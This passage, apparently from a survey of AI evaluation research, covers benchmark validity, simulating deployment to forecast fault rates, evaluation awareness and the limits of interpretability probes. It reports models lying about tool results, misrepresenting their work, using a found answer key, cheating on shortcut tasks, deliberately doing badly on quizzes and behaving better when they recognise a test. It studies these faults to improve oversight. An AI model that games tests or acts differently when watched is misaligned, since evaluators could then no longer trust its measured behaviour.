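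METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a review of 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, by four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness. The sample was small, and the reviewers did not run the projects' code.

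METR adjusted the models' approval rates because reviewers disagree. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with human reviewers than with automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so about a third of it came from the reviewers' strictness.

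Some rejected patches had only poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. Automatic tests can miss such faults, and they can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks. OpenAI says the tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one specific change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what any good solution must do. This also helps explain why a bad solution can pass. METR's maintainers found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of the 27 problems they checked, a much lower rate than in OpenAI's audit of problems that models often failed.

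The gap between tests and reviewers may not be constant, so an evaluator can't just subtract it. METR estimates that it widened by about 10 points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025, but this trend was barely distinguishable from chance. When METR included only models that led the field on release, the estimate was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. An evaluator would need to check the 24-point gap again before applying it to a model from late 2026.

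The METR study measures what the agents did by default, with one attempt and no feedback. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults, so METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. But an employer who reads a score of 60% as "fixes 60% of our bugs" would still overestimate how many bugs the agents fix by default, even if they are capable of more.

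### Replaying real conversations

Propensities need a different kind of forecast, because a model may misbehave in one conversation out of ten thousand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes such forecasts from past user conversations.

The researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then settle on a set of graders, which are instructions to another model to decide whether a reply shows a particular fault. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that fault. After the release, the researchers apply the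 same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The study tracked 20 faults in the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The study excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat.

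The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, covering nine kinds of forbidden content. The other was the assumption that each fault would stay exactly as common as it had been with the previous model.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a fault covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that the Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that subject, so their results gave no sign that the rate would change. However, 13 cases is a small sample, and several involve the same fault at successive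 releases.

Predicting how common a fault will be is harder. Across 60 pairs of fault and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is to be expected, because some faults are always far more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

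The simulation also had no overall advantage when compared directly with the unchanged rates. It did better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, so errors on common faults count heavily. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
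|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the assumption of unchanged rates could not do. It also predicted that inventing facts would become half as common, but it became more common. That one error was large enough to make the simulation less accurate overall than the assumption of unchanged rates.

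Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. An evaluator can't use this division before release, because she doesn't yet know which rates will change. She can, however, see how far each forecast is from the old rate. Six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of about two or more, and four of these correctly predicted the direction of the change.

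The method may predict the direction of a change better than the rate of a behaviour because it forecasts direction by comparing simulations of the old and new models. If the simulation halves every model's apparent rate of harassment, the predicted direction is unaffected, but the predicted rate is half what it should be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change in the rate would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of about three.

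Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later simulated that release and found that the audit would have caught it. This evidence is limited because it comes from one fairly common fault, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit detects any fault that occurs at least ten times, a new fault is unlikely to have affected more than about 3 replies in 100,000.

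### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users start bringing different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. The researchers separated the two causes by having GPT-5.4 also reply to openings from its own conversations after release. Write *S*(old) for the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S*(new) for the rate with openings from its own, and *R* for the real rate. Then

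*S*(old)/*R* = [*S*(old)/*S*(new)] × [*S*(new)/*R*].

The left side is the forecast error. In the first bracket, the model and the simulation are the same and only the openings differ, so it measures the effect of a changed mix of conversations. In the second, the model and the mix are the same, and the difference is the simulated environment. The two errors can cancel. If old openings double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

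The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In the reweighting formula, the mix *P*\*(*z*) had shifted fairly little, and the large errors came from the rates within each kind of conversation.

One reason is that GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 within a few months, and people kept asking ChatGPT for much the same things. The researchers warn that this would not hold if a new model could suddenly do something its predecessor couldn't. But the simulation used different software from the live product to produce replies. The researchers suspect this was the main fault and say they have since corrected it. Tool use remains difficult to simulate because calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, and a replay can't easily restore the web as it was when the user wrote.

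Prediction is much harder for agents, because one task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on the real files could cause the damage the evaluator is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate plausible tool results, and tried this on about 120,000 records of its own employees using Codex. The researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of tool results, and read-only access to network services.

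To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. This judge chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulation used none of this extra information and in 49.5% when it used all of it, close to the 50% expected from perfect imitation. The researchers had tuned the simulation against this same judge, so another judge might spot differences that it missed. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the replays as in the real records, which is more reassuring because evaluators want to predict those rates.

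### How much the forecasts prove

OpenAI was testing its own models on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the main study. But the researchers publicly registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

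The table shows how the statistical tests changed. Each figure is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than its rival.

| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

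The forecasts OpenAI made before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat either alternative method. The later forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts, but the researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages. Their method has shown promise in predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common, but it has yet to pass a strict test of predicting how often the behaviour will occur.

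The graders are another weak point. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a grader's consistent errors affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but some of them also rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions, and a future model might reason less openly.

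### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot see ChatGPT's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of fault in the new replies with the rates in real use.

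The old conversations were still useful. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although people had written those messages to much earlier models. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would show less of a fault, compared with 50% by chance.

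The predictions were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools, inventing facts and promising to work in the background. They report that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error they give for all eight kinds of dishonesty, a factor of 3.6, since the six are among the eight. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so their errors do seem to be larger, though it is unclear by how much. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two messages from the user, so the model had few chances to lose track of a long job or to claim that it had finished one.

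Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error across types of dishonesty only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. They had scores for 11 of these models from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chat might reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in extreme situations. It is equally possible that Petri's totals mostly reflect everyday failings, such as making things up. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. Agreement between the two tests does not show how either one relates to the rare disasters that Petri is meant to anticipate.

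### Behaviours too rare to appear in the sample

Replaying conversations can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky kinds of conversation, then correcting the estimate for how often those kinds occur in real use. This works if the evaluator knows which kinds are risky.

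The rule of three uses only the number of failures, so a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. But a model that has never produced a harmful answer may have come closer to producing one on some requests than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each request, the probability that the model would give the harmful answer if someone asked many times. When the answer is a fixed piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, without waiting for the text to appear.

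They then look at the most dangerous requests in the sample. The worst request tends to get worse as the sample grows, and they found that this happens in a regular way. If *p* is the highest probability among *n* requests, then −log *p* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, gives reasons to expect such a pattern.

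Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the chance will be 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 requests, 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000, and about 32% for the worst of a million. A tester who sent each of her 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no such instructions, yet a million users' requests would probably include one that produces them about a third of the time.

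The researchers estimate the trend from the spread of the highest probabilities within a single sample. They report successful forecasts of behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

The forecast depends on users' requests coming from the same source as the tested ones, and on the trend continuing beyond the data. A new tool, or a trick nobody in the sample had tried for getting round refusals, could make both conditions fail. The six-digit lock is an extreme case, because failed codes show no trend towards the one that works.

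## What if a model can tell a test from real use?

People who forecast a model's behaviour from test results usually assume that it will treat a user's request as it treated the same request in a test. This may be false if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test.

An evaluator can account for an ordinary change of environment by including some features of the new environment in the test, such as longer tasks. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises may add no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

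Suppose one model in ten behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the rest always behave well. An evaluator who picks a model at random has a 10% chance of getting one of the first kind. If such a model recognises every test, it will pass them all, as the other models do. A perfect record therefore leaves the probability at 10%, however many tests the evaluator runs.

Now suppose that 20% of tests go unrecognised and that a conditional model misbehaves in 5% of those. It misbehaves in 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of all tests, so its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean tests, the probability that the evaluator has such a model is

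(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

This works only if the tests are independent. If all 300 take place in the same simulated office, the model might recognise all of them or none. If there is an 80% chance that it recognises them all, the clean record lowers the probability only to about 8%.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluators need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They often count how many times the model mentions being tested, because they can search its written reasoning for such mentions. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and its behaviour may stay the same even when it does mention the test.

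*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Its answers to those questions were therefore poor evidence that it could do the research.

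A model may recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on internal representations, which found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. They conclude that models recognise tests considerably more often than they mention them. However, Anthropic's figures don't include a measure of whether the models behaved differently in comparable real use.

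*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares internal signals with written replies in six open models. In all six, a simple measurement of the activations separated benchmark questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies would mention a test. This may be partly because the signal reflects the style of the questions as well as any recognition of a test.

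Asking the model directly is not reliable either. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) asked 11 models to classify descriptions of situations as testing or real use. The smallest Llama model was right in 51% of its usable answers, which is about chance, although its activations separated the two groups better than those of any other model. Manek cautions that measuring activations this way shows the information is present, not that the model uses it.

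### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which researchers trained models not to scheme, meaning not to covertly pursue aims that their developers or users would reject. Covert behaviour in tests became less common, but the models also became more aware of their situation. To find out whether this awareness mattered, the researchers changed the models' reasoning about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced it.

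The experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation between mentioning a test and behaving better, which could arise if the most artificial scenarios were also the least tempting. Changing the reasoning itself changed behaviour, so at least part of the improvement after training depended on the models' awareness of being tested. How much of the improvement would survive in real use is unknown, because even the runs with that reasoning suppressed were tests. Similarly, the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to suspicion of fake content made misbehaviour more common.

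Researchers can also change what a model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, after cheating very little on most of the purpose-built traps in peralice's benchmark.

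A model can mention testing more often without behaving better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade, reward or monitor the model. They followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the scenarios, misbehaviour stayed about as common or became more common.

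Later training had different effects in different scenarios. In one that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its metagaming. In another scenario, where the model could deliberately do badly on a quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

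A model may also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published by OpenAI in November 2026. They tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in Codex records. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

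The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The runs may have differed in other ways, and a clear warning could have made both the right guess and the right action more likely. Hsu and Arnesen also say they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Still, an evaluator who assumed that awareness of testing always makes a model look better would have corrected these scores in the wrong direction.

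A test can be hard to use at all when the direction and size of the effect are uncertain. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Measuring the difference

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap in behaviour directly. Their "Evaluation Differential" is

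ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use),

where *P*(test) is how often a behaviour occurs in contexts that look like tests, and *P*(use) is how often it occurs when the same tasks appear in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The definition does not require the model to be aware of anything, so an evaluator can apply it without settling what the model recognises.

A model's average score over test-like and use-like contexts provably can't reveal how much its behaviour differs between them. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like contexts and never in use-like ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. On an equal mix of contexts, both score 50%, but the gap between the two contexts is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

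If recognition is the only thing that separates the two kinds of context, we can break the differential into two parts. Let *r* be the share of cases that the model takes for tests, and let *m* be its rate of misbehaviour. Then

ED = [*r*(test) − *r*(use)] × [*m*(recognised) − *m*(unrecognised)].

In the earlier example, the conditional model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those it recognises, but it misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real use. Suppose it also mistakes 10% of real use for testing. It then misbehaves in 1% of tests (20% × 5%) and 4.5% of real cases (90% × 5%), so the differential for misbehaviour is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0 − 5) = −3.5 percentage points.

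Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. OpenAI had earlier found metagaming in only about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI's figures came from general samples of use and counted only cases that people had confirmed, whereas Hsu and Arnesen selected situations that resembled a safety test.

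The differential affects some safety claims more than others. If a model has done something in a test, the claim that it can do it under those conditions still holds. A claim about how often the model does it in use becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of tests, with an acceptable limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is above the limit. They would accept that the Apollo Research and OpenAI study shows training reduced scheming under the test conditions, but not that it establishes a lasting reduction in use.

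The main difficulty is estimating *P*(use) before release. The evaluator has to build contexts that resemble use, and if the model recognises these as tests too, it may behave equally well in both sets. The estimated differential would then be close to zero even if the model behaves worse in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend checking whether independent judges can tell the contexts apart, but a model may notice differences that people miss. Some tasks, such as scenarios invented to provoke misconduct, may have no natural counterpart in use, in which case the differential would be undetermined.

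### Making tests realistic

The formula allows for two remedies. Developers can try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they classify a situation as a test. Evaluators, who can't change the model, can try to make their tests look more like real use, so that the model classifies both as tests equally often.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried this in a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. They adapted Petri to simulate a coding assistant inside an AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. The tools and instructions imitated those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

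Souly and colleagues checked how realistic the simulation was using records of their own institute's use of Claude Code. They summarised the tasks in those records and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models were therefore poor at distinguishing simulated sessions from real ones when the tasks were ordinary.

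Models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, distinguishing them from the real sessions with high accuracy and often pointing to the sensitive, high-stakes nature of the work. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by flaws in the environment. If models received equally sensitive tasks in real use, this awareness would not make the forecast less accurate, because they would be just as suspicious there. But such tasks are probably rare outside tests at present.

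Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but several features of the study limit what that result can establish. Without written reasoning, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning. When the tested model became suspicious, the model running the simulation could also go back and try a different approach. The tested model might still be suspicious in the last attempt without showing it, so the researchers reported suspicion across all attempts as well as in the last one. They also warn that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping detection.

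*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An evaluator might therefore gain more by choosing a task that somebody would really assign than by adding detail to an unlikely scenario.

Plausible test tasks can come from real use. In July 2026 OpenAI described building tests from failures it had seen while using a long-running model internally, and reported that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests cover only the kinds of failure already noticed. Replays of real conversations can cover a wider range, and models recognise them as tests less often than they recognise invented scenarios. Infobae notes that a model may still detect the simulation if the simulated tool results are inconsistent.

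No test design is likely to stay realistic for long. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, so an environment that seemed real to one may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But Manek found that evaluation awareness did not increase steadily with size among the open models he studied. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes running fixed tests, monitoring models during training and use, and searching adversarially for faults.

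An evaluator who reuses old tests on a new model should first check how often the new model recognises them. If a conditional model would fail to recognise only 2% of the tests instead of 20%, then 300 clean results lower the probability that the new model is conditional from 10% to just 7.6%. Lowering it to 0.5% would take about 3,000 clean results.

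## Do findings about internal mechanisms generalise any better?

An evaluator who can't stop a model from recognising her tests might look inside it instead. The components that run during a test are still present in deployment, so a mechanism found in one setting might explain behaviour in the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents the field as a path to understanding how systems will behave in unfamiliar situations. But researchers find a mechanism by running the network on inputs they have chosen. If they claim it works the same way on other inputs, they are extrapolating, just as behavioural testers do.

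### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. To build one that detects requests for help with hacking, for example, researchers run the network on harmful and harmless requests and record the activations at one layer, which are a list of numbers *x* for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant *b* to get a score, *w*·*x* + *b*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The probe then flags any new request that scores above a chosen threshold. Running a probe takes little extra computation, because the network has already computed the activations. But a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which could be the intent of the requests or an incidental difference such as punctuation.

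Activation patching, as in the earlier example about capital cities, tests whether a component affects the answer. Researchers have used related interventions on commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. If researchers patch each component in turn and keep the ones that matter, they have a candidate circuit. They can then disable the rest of the network to check whether the circuit still gives the right answer. The result applies to the sentences they chose, and a component that matters for those may do nothing when a user words the question differently.

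Locating a component also doesn't explain what it does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies find a part with a causal effect on behaviour but never specify the operation it performs. Their example is factual recall in language models. Researchers had located layers that carry factual information, but later work found that changing those layers didn't necessarily edit the facts effectively.

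Sparse autoencoders address the problem that one unit often helps to encode several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the original list from them:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*.

Each *f* is the strength of one latent, each *d* is the fixed pattern of activations that goes with it, and *c* is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many latents, so almost every *f* is zero for any given token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and label it, for example as "question marks". According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied this method to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

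An autoencoder's latents depend on the text used in training, and it can rebuild activations well without finding the concepts behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

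Researchers also label individual neurons by looking at the sentences that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to ones that began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, its top ones included people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

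The patterns within each collection were real. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random combination of neurons. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that the network used a particular neuron to represent a concept.

This happens because BERT gives sentences on similar subjects similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a subject, which differs between collections. Similarly, most people in Italy's northernmost villages speak German and many in Finland's speak Sami, but "north" doesn't mean either language.

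Some relationships did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs in any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons associated with predicting a specific next word are less likely to mislead researchers, because they should predict that word in any context. Each set of texts came from at least two sources, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activation in only one kind of text.

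### Simplified copies of a network

To understand a complicated network, researchers often simplify part of it, check that the network's outputs stay the same, and study the simpler version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether these simplified versions still match the original on new kinds of input.

Researchers trained two-layer networks to close brackets. After "{ [", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". The training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned to close brackets perfectly in familiar patterns and almost perfectly in new ones. When the nesting went deeper than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

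The researchers then made a copy of the network with simplified attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. They kept only the directions in which the relevant activations varied most across a sample of training strings. With only four directions left, the copy made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often differed from the original, which was still nearly always right. Anyone using the copy to explain the network would therefore have predicted errors that the network did not make.

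Another simplification, which let each token draw on only the earlier token with the highest attention score, had the opposite effect. The simplified copy matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have led researchers to overestimate the network.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first copy kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needed for new patterns. Such details can account for little of the variation in the activations and still be essential for some inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar loss in a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it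 did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

Four-layer networks that completed computer code showed the same problem. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java programs and then simplified one attention component at a time. When a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unfamiliar programming languages. But the simplified networks matched the originals about as well on Java programs with deeper nesting as on ordinary ones. An explanation that holds in one new environment may therefore fail in another.

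### Do probes work on unfamiliar requests?

A good probe might generalise well, and so be useful, even if it doesn't explain the network and researchers don't know why it works. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with probes that detected harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They used an unfamiliar test set of requests from other sources, tricks for getting round refusals that weren't in the training set, and harmless requests that looked harmful.

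A linear probe on all the activations generalised better than probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder latents. The linear probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single latent could not fit even the training examples, and those that used about 20 did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. They thought a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on the most important concepts, while a linear probe might pick up accidental differences between the training examples.

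Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations after the autoencoder had rebuilt them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this lowered their scores by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. As with the bracket networks, the information lost in the simplification had little effect on the results until the inputs changed. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar requests only to 0.039.

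The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test the main claims about sparse autoencoders, because a classifier that used only a few of a network's concepts might not generalise better even if those concepts had been identified perfectly. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, and that his doubts also rested on several other disappointing results. Marks is right that this one task can't settle whether the latents match the network's concepts, but the experiment is evidence against the practical hope that probes built from the latents would generalise better.

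The autoencoders did help the researchers improve their data. One latent, which responded to question marks, separated the two classes very well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected such differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's success may be partly due to the autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify similar flaws.

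Linear probes did much worse when the inputs changed in another way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs, because adding prompts of up to a million tokens made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large blocks of code. The table compares several probes with two Gemini models that read the text and classified it as harmful or not.

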